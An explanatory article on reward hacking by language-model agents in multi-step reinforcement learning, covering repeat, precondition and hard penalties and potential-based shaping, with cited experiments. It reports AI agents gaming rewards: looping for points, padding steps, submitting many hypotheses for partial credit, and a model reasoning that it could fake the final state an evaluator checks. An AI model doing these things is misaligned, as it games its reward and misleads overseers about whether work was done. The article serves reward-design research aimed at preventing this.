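# Penalties against reward hacking in multi-step reinforcement learning: repeated actions, unmet prerequisites and skipped phases

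## How agents exploit rewards in tasks with many steps

In reinforcement learning, a computer program (the agent) acts and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers now train large language models this way to search the web, write software and operate computers over dozens of steps. The reward only approximates what the designer wants, and a long task gives an agent many chances to collect it without doing the work. The agent may repeat a rewarded step, act before it has the information it needs, or skip part of the job. Designers often respond with penalties, which are negative rewards for unwanted behaviour. But a penalty is part of the reward too, and a badly written one creates new ways to score well without doing the task.

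### Basic concepts

At each step, the agent is in some *state*, meaning everything that affects what can happen next, and it chooses an *action*. The environment, such as a game, web browser or server, then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is often zero. The agent rarely sees the whole state. It sees an observation, such as the log lines returned by a query, which may not show the cause of a fault.

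The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines actions at the finest scale, where each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one) and the state is the prompt plus all the text so far. People who build agents usually treat a complete command or tool call as one action, and that action together with the environment's reply as one step. Step limits and penalties normally refer to these larger units.

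An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure, the agent's own stop or a step limit. The record of an episode, with its observations, actions and rewards, is a *rollout*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, and training tries to raise its average. Some methods discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

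return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward for the current action counts in full, the next at 0.9 of its value and the one after that at 0.81. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task could go on forever, and it reduces the value of delayed rewards. Language-model episodes always end, and according to Yang and colleagues nearly all training frameworks for these models set γ to 1. A reward then has the same value whenever it arrives, so finishing late doesn't lower an agent's total reward unless the designer penalizes delay.

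The simplest scheme is an *outcome reward*, which the environment gives at the end of the task based only on the result, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. It is easy to write and hard to exploit, but it has two weaknesses in long tasks. First, a policy that fails every attempt gets the same reward each time, so it can't learn which attempt came closest. Second, the reward ignores how the agent reached the result. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that phones companies on a customer's behalf. Calling outside business hours or bypassing a bank's authentication steps can settle a dispute sooner, so training on the result alone may favour the conduct that makes the agent unusable.

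For both reasons, designers add rewards or penalties along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*. It can speed up learning a great deal, but Yang and colleagues point out that the policy can exploit every added component. For example, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, warns that if an agent that has to fill in and submit a web form is rewarded for each field, it will learn to fill fields over and over and never submit.

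Much of the recent work on language-model agents uses *group-relative training*. Its best-known form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The trainer runs the current policy several times on the same task, scores each rollout, subtracts the group's mean score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage. Training makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Four rollouts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping the division because it biases training. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing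 to training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimated from solve rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight.

The outcome-reward version of GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the agent skips a check and still succeeds, training reinforces the skipping along with the useful work. GRPO also compares each rollout with the others in its group. A rollout that collects a few extra rewards the others missed scores above the group mean, and the next policy collects those rewards more often.

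### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting high reward without doing the task as the designer intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players aim to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing well enough. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly and knock over three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

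The learning algorithm worked as intended. Circling in the lagoon earned more reward than any normal finish could, so a better algorithm would only have learned to circle more efficiently. DeepMind (2020) treats the reward for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best.

Language-model agents fall into the same loop, though not always for the same reason. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a small grid version of the boat race into text. The boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the intended task is to complete laps, and a hidden score measures how well the agent does that task. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, ended up stepping back and forth between two cells. It noted the oscillation in its written reasoning but continued. Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14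 billion parameters with GRPO. The visible reward climbed to about +22, while the hidden score finished near 0.

The models settled on the loop even though completing laps would have earned about +50 on the hidden score and, by the researchers' estimate, more visible reward too. They found the loop at once, GRPO reinforced it, and no rollout ever completed a lap that GRPO could have favoured in its comparison. An exploit can take hold because it earns the most reward, as in CoastRunners, or merely because the policy finds it first. Making honest work earn the most reward is therefore necessary but may not be enough. Instructions also helped only partly. When Çağatan and Zhao told an untrained Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, while a related reasoning model reached 48 with no description of the task at all.

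Reward hacking is harder to notice in ordinary applications. Verma trained a search agent on a reward for correctness plus four smaller terms: a bonus for answers that the retrieved text supported, and penalties for heavy tool use, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The training reward was about 0.50 and looked healthy while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Only a separate test of accuracy revealed the decline. The three penalties, including the one for repeated searches, did not prevent it. The agent could earn the bonus and avoid the penalties whether or not its answer was right.

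### An example: repairing an online service

For example, an agent might have to repair a failing online service. A good engineer would work through five phases: inspect the logs, diagnose the fault, repair it, verify that the service works again, and close the incident. The episode ends when the agent closes the incident or has taken 20 steps. Rewards add up without discounting. The designer's first draft of the reward gives 0.1 for every log query and 1 for closing the incident with the service healthy.

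| Phase | What the agent does | Steps on the careful path | First-draft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Queries the logs | 3 | 0.1 per query |
| Diagnose | Records the cause of the fault | 1 | None |
| Repair | Changes a setting, restarts a component or undoes a recent release | 1 | None |
| Verify | Tests whether the service works again | 1 | None |
| Close | Marks the incident as resolved | 1 | 1 if the service is healthy |

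The careful path takes 7 steps. The draft is a reasonable first attempt, since an untrained policy may go a long time without repairing anything, and the 0.1 reward gives it some incentive to look at the logs in the meantime. But the draft rewards queries whether or not they are useful, and it gives no reward for diagnosis, repair or verification as such.

### Three exploits and the penalties that answer them

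The careful path leaves most of the 20 steps unused, and the draft rewards a log query at any step, so an agent can repeat the same query and collect the reward each time. This is the same exploit as in the lagoon example, and it also appears outside games. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques and was rewarded partly for their similarity to human ones. Late in training, it repeatedly produced identical critiques, and its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for the final result fell. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes how an agent that is supposed to fix a program and retry can instead rerun the same test command several times, which a language model grading the record mistakes for persistence. The remedy is a *repeat penalty*, a deduction for an action or result that has already occurred in the episode.

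An agent can also act too early. In the service example, it might restart a component before reading the logs, or change a setting before recording a diagnosis. A restart sometimes fixes a problem that nobody has investigated, and the draft then gives the full reward of 1 for a lucky guess. A *precondition penalty* deducts reward when the agent acts before doing what the action requires. Li and Shi tested rules of this kind, including checking a precondition before acting and reading something before changing it, on simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks. Agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode.

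An agent can follow a rule about order without using what it has learned. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that hack rewards by calling a search tool and then guessing the answer from prior belief. In the service example, an agent could query the logs, ignore the results and restart the same component as always. This would pass a check that only requires a query before the restart.

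An agent can also skip a phase. The reward for closing depends on the service's condition at that moment, so an agent whose repair worked earns the same reward whether or not it verified the repair. An agent might even skip the repair and tamper with whatever the environment uses to measure the service's health. *Tmax* (2026), which trained agents to work through a computer's command line, reports a similar case. One task asked a 9-billion-parameter model to process financial documents, but the model's search for the files found nothing. The model wrote a script that would have worked had the files existed. It then reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state, and set out to create that state by hand. The attempt scored 0, but a looser test would have rewarded it.

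Designers often want a *hard penalty* for skipped phases, which is a deduction or rule meant to be so severe that no other reward in the episode can offset it. For example, the agent might get no reward for closing a task if the record contains no verification step.

The last two exploits overlap. An agent that repairs before diagnosing has acted too early, but it can still go back and diagnose. If it closes the incident without ever diagnosing, it has skipped the phase. A program can check a precondition when the agent acts, but it can confirm that a phase is missing only when the episode ends or the agent takes a step that rules the phase out. Closing the incident before verifying both violates a precondition and skips a phase, so a designer may treat it under either rule. All three penalties are added to the outcome reward rather than replacing it, because an agent that faces only penalties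 does best by doing nothing, which is known as the inaction trap.

The names repeat penalty, precondition penalty and hard penalty are descriptive, and the literature has no settled terms. Li and Shi's "path penalties" cover both repeated requests and unmet preconditions. Verma lists a "loop penalty" for repeated identical actions and an "invalid-action penalty". In *Lean4AgenticRL*, the check for consecutive repetition is part of a "toolcall low-level reward" which, despite its name, gives each step either 0 or −1. It is therefore safer to compare systems by what triggers a deduction than by what the deduction is called.

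## Removing the payment for an exploit before adding a penalty

In the repair example, the agent repeats log queries because the draft reward function gives it 0.1 for each one. The designer could cancel this reward with a penalty, but changing the reward itself is usually safer because it removes a reason to misbehave without adding another term for the agent to work around. Both fixes require the designer to first find out which actions earn reward.

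### Adding up what each policy earns

A practical way to start is to write down several policies, including lazy and perverse ones, and work out the return of each by hand. For the draft reward, this takes a few minutes:

| Policy | Steps | Reward for queries | Reward for closing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful path: 3 queries, then diagnose, repair, verify and close | 7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
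| Looping: query the logs until the step limit | 20 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Padding: 16 queries, then diagnose, repair, verify and close | 20 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Padding with skipped phases: 18 queries, then repair and close | 20 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

Looping never repairs anything, yet it earns a higher return than the careful path. Padding earns more than either and also leaves the service healthy. A designer who watches only the success rate will therefore miss the padding, since the rate could reach 100% while the agent wastes 13 steps in every episode. The padding is visible in the episode length, which grows to the full 20 steps, and in the return, which rises above the 1.3 that a good episode should earn. Logging each part of the reward separately also helps, because the query reward would climb from 0.3 to 1.6 while the closing reward stayed at 1.

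A larger reward for success doesn't solve this. If the reward for closing were 10, the careful path would earn 10.3 and looping still only 2.0, but padding would earn 11.6. The gap between padding and the careful path stays at 1.3, because the agent can fill each of the 13 spare steps with a query worth 0.1.

Group-relative training uses these differences in return to decide which actions to make more or less likely. Suppose a group contains two careful rollouts that each return 1.3, a looping one that returns 2.0 and a padded one that returns 2.6. The mean is 1.8. The careful rollouts fall 0.5 below it, so training makes their actions less likely, while the looping rollout gets a positive advantage even though it left the service broken.

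The same exercise works on real code. One openly published environment for training agents on cloud incidents gives a reward of 0.05 the first time the agent uses a diagnostic tool on a particular service, and 0.01 each time it repeats the query. After the halfway point, every step also subtracts 0.02, so repeating a query increases the total reward only in the first half of the episode. A larger flaw is that the environment gives 0.10 for any repair action that the scenario doesn't list as wrong, without checking whether the agent has already performed it. With a limit of 20 steps, an agent could apply one accepted repair 19 times and collect a net 1.72 before submitting its answer. The environment adds the final grade to a running total but not to the reward it returns at each step, so a trainer that summed the step rewards would train the agent on the bonuses without the grade.

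### Deleting a bonus or paying it once

The simplest repair is to delete the query bonus. The careful path and padding then both earn a reward of 1, and looping earns 0. Padding no longer adds reward, although there is still no penalty for it.

Removing the reward for an exploit can also remove guidance early in training, which can be a serious loss for a weak model. A student project in cybersecurity encountered both the exploit and the lack of guidance. It trained a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters to break into a small network of deliberately vulnerable machines, alongside a second agent that defended them. At first the attacker received a large bonus for every valid command. It settled into cycling through port scans, which check whether a machine accepts connections, because each scan earned the bonus and the bonuses added up over a long episode. The students reduced the bonus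 and penalized repeated scanning, but made no comparison that would separate the effects of the two changes.

The bonus could not be removed altogether because, when rewards were rare or mostly negative, the model's commands degenerated into broken syntax and unrelated text. A small reward for commands that ran kept training stable. In the final version, a command that parsed and ran without error earned 0.025 after scaling, while reading the administrator's protected file brought the attacker's reward to 8.0 on the main scale. The model could still learn to write commands from the bonus, but the bonus was now too small to outweigh the reward for the task.

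Where guidance is worth keeping, the designer can reward each thing only once. In the repair example, suppose there are three log sources and the agent earns 0.1 for its first query of each. The careful path still earns 1.3, looping earns 0.3 and padding earns 1.3. The designer has to decide when two queries count as the same, or the agent could reword a query and earn the reward again. Rewarding by log source avoids this problem because the agent can't invent new sources.

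Even a one-time bonus can keep an agent from finishing its task. The student project also gave a one-time bonus for leaking login credentials, and the attacker learned to leak them and stop. Going further meant attempting harder commands that often failed, and the reward penalized failed attacks, so a weak policy probably did better on average by stopping there. The students removed the bonus and report that this was necessary for the attacker to go on to the administrator's file. Their final reward still gave credentials some value, as the lowest of four levels: 0.5 for credentials, 1.5 for running code on a target, 3.5 for an ordinary user's protected file and 8.0 for the administrator's. The attacker earned the difference whenever it reached a higher level than before, so repeating an old success earned no further reward.

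After training, the attacker stole credentials in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the untrained model, and read a user's file in 21%, compared with 2%. It read the administrator's file once. Even so, its mean reward was lower than that of the untrained model, which mostly ran safe scans. These figures come from a single training run, so they are more useful for illustrating the traps than for measuring how well the repairs work.

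### Making a repeated submission worth nothing

A similar fix applies when the agent can submit an answer for partial credit. In *sre-gym*, an environment built for a 2026 hackathon, an agent repairs simulated online services, much as in the running example, and can submit a hypothesis about the fault. According to the project's *Reward design* document, a hypothesis earns 0.04 for the right cause, up to 0.03 for naming the affected services, up to 0.03 for a good next action and up to 0.02 for well-judged confidence.

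During early development, a language-model agent submitted four different hypotheses, one for each plausible cause, and collected partial credit on all of them. The designers responded by making a second identical hypothesis worth 0. This rule would not have stopped the agent, because its four hypotheses were all different, although *Reward design* states that the rule ends the strategy. A hypothesis with the wrong cause can still earn 0.03 for naming the right services, while the step it takes deducts 0.01. Even if its recommended action is also wrong, which deducts a further 0.012, a cautious guess can earn a small net reward.

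It is a mistake to block the exact repetition and leave the reward in place. The designers could instead reward only the last hypothesis before the episode ends. They could also reward each new hypothesis only for its improvement over the best earlier one, so that the total never exceeds the value of the best. The second rule would stop the agent from collecting the same partial credit four times, but it would still reward trying every cause until one was right, so rewarding only the last hypothesis is stricter.

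### Paying for changes in a potential

Paying for improvement has a general form. The designer attaches a number to every state, called its *potential* and written Φ (phi), which estimates how far the task has progressed. The agent then earns reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. For a move from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor that the trainer uses. With γ = 1, this is simply the change in potential.

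Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of shaping reward can guarantee this if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment responds to actions or what the original reward is. The result explained some well-known failures. For example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles because it earned reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away.

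In the repair example, the designer could delete the query bonus and let the potential rise by 0.2 with each completed phase. The third query completes the inspection. With γ = 1, the careful path then earns the following:

| Event | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the inspection | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Record a diagnosis | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0 |
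| Repair the fault | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Verify the repair | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Close the incident | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

The shaping rewards add up to 0, and the return is 1. An agent that only queries the logs gains 0.2 when it completes the inspection, gains nothing from further queries and loses the 0.2 when the episode ends. A plain bonus for each repair would reward an agent for repeatedly breaking and repairing the service. With shaping, breaking the service lowers the potential by as much as repairing it raised it, so the cycle earns nothing.

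The proof for a whole episode needs only addition. Write Φ₀ for the potential at the start, Φ₁ for the potential after one step, and so on. In the return, each later reward carries one more factor of γ. The first three shaping rewards therefore contribute

γΦ₁ − Φ₀

γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) = γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁

γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − γ²Φ₂

The term γΦ₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ₂. They cancel, leaving γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of T steps, the total is

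γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel out, and the agent can't affect the starting potential. If the final potential is 0, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, so a better policy stays better by the same margin.

### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The final potential depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the danger with an agent that can end an episode in either of two states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without shaping, the agent should choose the reward of 100. With shaping, and starting from a potential of 0, it gets 1,000γ for the zero-reward ending and 100 + 10γ for the other. The zero-reward ending therefore gives the higher return whenever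 γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10, as nearly every discount factor in use does.

Grześ shows that fixing this requires a potential of 0 wherever an episode stops, including at a step limit. The shaping reward on the last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained or lost from shaping. Setting that final reward to 0 instead doesn't work, because the same imbalance can occur in the states just before the end. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

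In the repair example, forgetting the rule would let an agent keep 0.2 for inspecting the logs and 0.2 for recording a diagnosis, even if it never repaired anything. A designer may want to give this partial credit, but it changes the agent's objective, so the theorem no longer applies.

Discounting can hide the error of leaving the potential in place when an episode ends. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) did this in the grid navigation experiments of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* when an agent ran out of time after 324 steps. Their discount factor of 0.99 shrinks the leftover potential to about 4% of its value. Language models are usually trained without discounting, so the whole amount would remain.

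With correct zeroing, potential-based shaping does not change the advantages in group-relative training if the trainer adds up all the rewards in a rollout and compares the totals. Every rollout of the same task begins in the same state, so each receives the same shaping total, and subtracting the group mean removes it. A group in which every rollout fails therefore still contributes nothing. Potential-based shaping can help only a trainer that gives credit to individual steps, for example by comparing the rewards that follow each one.

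*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for learners that keep estimates of how much reward will follow each action, shaping produces the same updates as starting those estimates at the potential. GRPO keeps no such estimates, so it cannot be initialized this way.

In practice, the terms cancel only if the program uses the same number for a state on entry and on exit. The student project used a language model to judge the potential of each state. If the model scores a state at 0.6 on arrival and 0.5 a moment later, the agent gains 0.1 from noise. The program should therefore score each state once and store the result. A model that changes during training needs more care, since the classical guarantee covers potentials that stay fixed, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

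### An unchanged best policy can still be hard to learn

The theorem establishes which policy is best, but not whether training will find it or what the agent will do in the meantime. Khabibullaev and Dandekar studied training in two small grid worlds, where the agent had to cross a line with a single opening to reach a goal in the opposite corner. In one world the line was a wall, and in the other it was lava, which ended the episode with no reward. The agent saw only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells and had no memory. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm that, unlike GRPO, learns to predict future reward. For each world and view, they changed only the reward, with ten runs per combination and 160 in total.

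One condition gave a bonus for every move that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moves away. None of its 20 runs learned the task. The agents went round in loops, and episodes that ran out of time collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses. When the same distance measure was written as a proper potential, such episodes collected 2.05 to 2.50, and most runs learned the task. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and collects up to 0.118 per cycle from the one-sided bonus. Repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to about 2.0, while the reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

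A correct potential could still be useless or harmful. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared one based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest path around obstacles. They measured the average success rate over the whole of training in the lava world:

| Reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 |

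The shortest-path potential helped because it led agents to the opening, which they had failed to find without shaping. The straight-line potential often pointed at the lava and gave no clear benefit. All three rewards have essentially the same best policy.

The straight-line potential also increased deaths early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% under the goal reward alone. This was partly due to the rule about final potentials. The potential rose from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because the episode ended there. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava brought an immediate shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward brought about 0.12. The shaping rewards added up to the same total over any complete episode, so dying was never the best choice, but the larger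 immediate reward still led an agent that had not yet learned to look ahead towards the lava.

A potential that rises from 0 has the opposite effect. If each phase in the repair example added 0.5 rather than 0.2, the potential would reach 2 before the agent closed the incident. Closing it would then give an immediate reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Waiting wouldn't help, since the agent would lose the 2 at the step limit anyway, but a learner that maximizes only the next reward would avoid closing. Keeping the potential small relative to the outcome reward reduces this problem.

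In the world with a wall, three of the ten shortest-path runs with the narrower view never learned, although every run with only the goal reward did. In these failed runs, episodes that timed out earned between 2.51 and 2.77 before discounting, more than the 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. This happens because, when γ is 0.99 and the potential is negative, an agent that stands still gets −0.01 times the potential, a small positive reward, at every step. With discounting, reaching the goal still earns more than timing out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then added 1 to the potential, which made the reward for standing still negative, but two of ten runs still failed and they could not identify the cause.

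These experiments trained small networks from scratch in simple environments, so the failure rates may not carry over to language models, but the arithmetic does. If a designer copies a shaping formula with γ = 0.99 into a trainer that doesn't discount, it will add a small reward or penalty at every step, and the shaping terms will no longer cancel.

### What a potential cannot remove

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, even when that policy exploits a fault. If the designer kept the bonus of 0.1 per query and added the potential from the table above, the careful path would still earn 1.3 and padding would still earn 2.6, because shaping adds 0 to both. In the boat race, adding a potential for progress around the course would leave circling in the lagoon as the best policy as long as the game score remained the base reward. The designer has to remove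 the faulty reward term first, and can then restore the guidance as a potential, which can also be based on a graph of which phases depend on which.

The same reasoning rules out a penalty that deters an exploit while leaving the best policy unchanged. Suppose a designer counts the history as part of the state and sets the potential to −0.2 times the number of repeated queries so far. Each repeat immediately lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, and after five repeats the potential is −1. The potential must return to 0 when the episode ends, so the last step adds 1 to the reward and cancels the deductions. The exploit's return is therefore unchanged, although a trainer that credits individual steps might still learn faster from the temporary losses.

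If the designer leaves out the refund, the five repeats permanently reduce the return by 1. The penalty now deters repetition by lowering the return of some policies and not others. The designer wants this when the original reward favours an exploit, but it also means that the theorem doesn't cover the penalty. The designer therefore has to check separately that the penalty hasn't made some other bad policy the best one.

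### Checking a claim of invariance

Designers sometimes cite the theorem for rewards that it doesn't cover. *Reward design* describes a potential for *sre-gym* that combines service health, user impact, how fast the service is using up its allowance for failures, and whether the agent has contained the fault. At each step, the agent receives the change in this potential, minus a step cost of 0.01, plus bonuses and minus penalties for particular actions. It also receives a final score of up to 0.85. The document cites Ng and colleagues and concludes that the best policy is the same with and without the shaped rewards.

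Adding up an episode gives a different answer:

return = final score + (final potential − starting potential) − 0.01 × steps + bonuses − penalties

Only the part in brackets telescopes. The environment's configuration file in Daksh Verma's *sre-engineer-llm* limits an episode to 13 steps, so the step cost can reach 0.13. A correct hypothesis adds at most 0.12. The penalties, for actions such as declaring the incident resolved too soon, can be larger than either. All three terms depend on what the agent does during the episode, and they can change which policy earns the most.

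Even if the costs, bonuses and penalties belong to the task itself and only the potential counts as shaping, the claim would still fail on the published formula, because nothing in it sets the potential to 0 at the end. If the weights on the services add up to 1, a healthy service with the fault contained ends at a potential of 1.0, more than the maximum final score. This leftover reward favours recovery and includes nothing for verification, although the final score was meant to balance the two, with up to 0.25 for recovery and 0.20 for verification.

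The leftover may also explain why the shaping appears to work. *Reward design* reports that in early tests with only an outcome reward, the reward stayed flat for more than 400 training steps, but it began to climb within 50 steps once the designers added shaping. It names GRPO as the training method. If the trainer compared whole rollouts, a properly zeroed potential would have cancelled within each group, so the improvement must have come from the terms that break the guarantee. A rising shaped reward is also weak evidence that the shaping works, since the agent can raise it by collecting bonuses.

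The measurements in *sre-gym* give some reason to suspect this. A random policy had a mean score of 0.230 and a simple hand-written policy had 0.187, though neither resolved any of the 18 incidents. *sre-gym* attributes the random policy's higher score to small positive credit for actions such as log queries. A query uses up a step and doesn't change the health of the services, so that credit can't come from the potential.

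A designer can test for invariance without training. They take several finished episodes that began in the same state, including failures and episodes that hit the step limit, and compute each return with and without the added terms. With γ = 1 and a correct potential, the two returns differ by the same amount in every episode. In *sre-gym*, two episodes that match except for one extra step with a fully correct hypothesis would differ by about 0.11.

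## Penalising repeated actions

Removing a faulty bonus doesn't always stop repetition. An agent may repeat actions because it is stuck, or because another part of the reward is higher for long records with many actions. A repeat penalty deducts reward each time the agent repeats an action, and its effect depends mostly on what the designer counts as a repeat.

### Four definitions of a repeat

A program can compare the agent's commands, its commands together with any changes made between them, the observations that come back, or the answers it submits. These definitions disagree about ordinary behaviour, as a few cases from the repair example show:

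| What the agent does | Same command | Same command, nothing changed since | Same observation | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a log query and gets the same lines | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | None |
| Rewords the query and gets the same lines | None | None | Penalty | None |
| Re-runs a failed health test after a repair, and it passes | Penalty | None | None | None |
| Keeps checking a restart that is still in progress | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | None |
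| Records the same wrong diagnosis after a failed repair | Penalty | None | Depends on the reply | Penalty |

Comparing commands takes the least computation of any method. The program stores each command, usually after removing trivial differences such as extra spaces, and checks whether later commands match it. This catches simple loops but misses reworded commands. It also penalizes running a test again after a fix, which is one of the most useful repeats in engineering. Designers can soften the rule by allowing a few repeats. *Lean4AgenticRL*, for example, has a rule that penalizes only the third run in a row of the same command.

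If the penalty for repeating an action applies only when nothing has changed since the last run, the agent can re-test after a fix without losing reward. The program that applies the penalty then needs a list of the actions that can change the environment. It will still penalise an agent that polls a slow job, because the job advances without the agent acting. A designer can avoid this by providing a command that waits until the job has finished.

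Comparing observations catches a reworded query that returns the same result. *StepSearch* (2025), which trains search agents, penalises each search by the share of retrieved documents that the agent received in earlier rounds, so a search that returns two such documents out of five has a penalty of 0.4.

But reasonable searches also return old documents. *ITER* (2026) found that, across four retrieval systems, an average of 54.9% of the documents an agent had opened appeared again in a later search. It warns that recurrence alone doesn't make a search redundant, and addresses the repetition by changing the search tool to account for the agent's earlier queries and reading. *SimRec* (2026), which trains agents to recommend products, uses a more lenient test, counting a search as non-redundant if the query is new and the results contain at least one new item.

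The narrowest definition covers only wrong answers that the agent submits again. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, gave a model several attempts at each mathematics problem and deducted

penalty = λ × (1 − number of different answers ÷ number of turns)

where λ (lambda) sets the size. Five identical wrong answers cost 0.8λ, while four different wrong answers followed by the right one cost nothing. The episode ends at the first correct answer, so any answer the agent repeats is one that the environment has already rejected. This definition therefore penalizes almost no useful repeats, but it ignores every action that isn't an answer.

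Dividing by the number of turns stops the penalty from growing with the length of the episode. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026) normalizes its repetition penalty by turns for the same reason. The drawback is that each repeat is penalized less in a longer episode. A single repeated answer adds a penalty of λ/2 in an episode of two turns and λ/10 in one of ten.

### The agent has to see its own history

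A penalty can teach an agent to avoid repeats only if the agent has information about its earlier actions. Liu and colleagues tested a model trained on single attempts, giving it five turns per problem. In about 70% of the cases where it never found the right answer, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

They explain this with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer. It is the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, the collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Training on single attempts tends to concentrate the model's probability on a few answers, which raises this number.

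A policy without access to its earlier attempts can reduce repetition only by spreading its probability over more answers. This makes its first attempt less likely to succeed if its most probable answer was usually right. If a policy has access to its failed attempts, it can try its most probable answer first and then switch. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy with access to the history succeeds at least as often as the best one without it.

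In this training method, the prompt lists every earlier answer followed by a message to try again. This improved accuracy over several turns by up to 14% compared with training on single attempts. That figure measures the benefit of practising with feedback, not the effect of the penalty.

Penalising repeated actions is harder in long tasks because the full record of the episode may not fit in the prompt. If the program checks the whole episode but the prompt shows only the last few steps, the agent can lose reward for repeating an action it can no longer see. The designer can add a short list of earlier commands and results to the prompt, or limit the check to the steps still in the prompt.

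### A penalty for repeated observations

The most detailed experiments come from Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. Their rule compares each new observation with all the earlier ones in the episode:

reward for the step = task reward − c, if the observation has appeared before

reward for the step = task reward, otherwise

The penalty weight c was 1/40 of the reward for success. A weight of 1/10 made training unstable, and 1/100 did no better than the baseline.

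The program looks for an exact match in the text. This works well in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, because the simulator builds its replies from fixed templates. It returns "Nothing happens." for every impossible action. The first such reply in an episode carries no penalty, and every later one carries a penalty of c, even if the agent tried a different action. The penalty therefore discourages impossible actions in general without the designer having to list them. However, it also applies when a later failure is informative, such as when an agent tries a different action and learns that it doesn't work either.

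Dupty and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using PPO and a limit of 50 steps per episode. They also trained it on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a limit of 15 steps. They compared the results with GiGPO, a group-relative training method designed for agents:

| Measure | GiGPO | PPO with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success in ALFWorld | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| Repetitive steps in ALFWorld | 45.3% | 11.5% |
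| Average episode length in ALFWorld | 32.3 steps | 22.0 steps |
| Success in WebShop | 65.0% | 78.3% |
| Repetitive steps in WebShop | 43.3% | 40.8% |
| Average episode length in WebShop | 5.5 steps | 5.2 steps |

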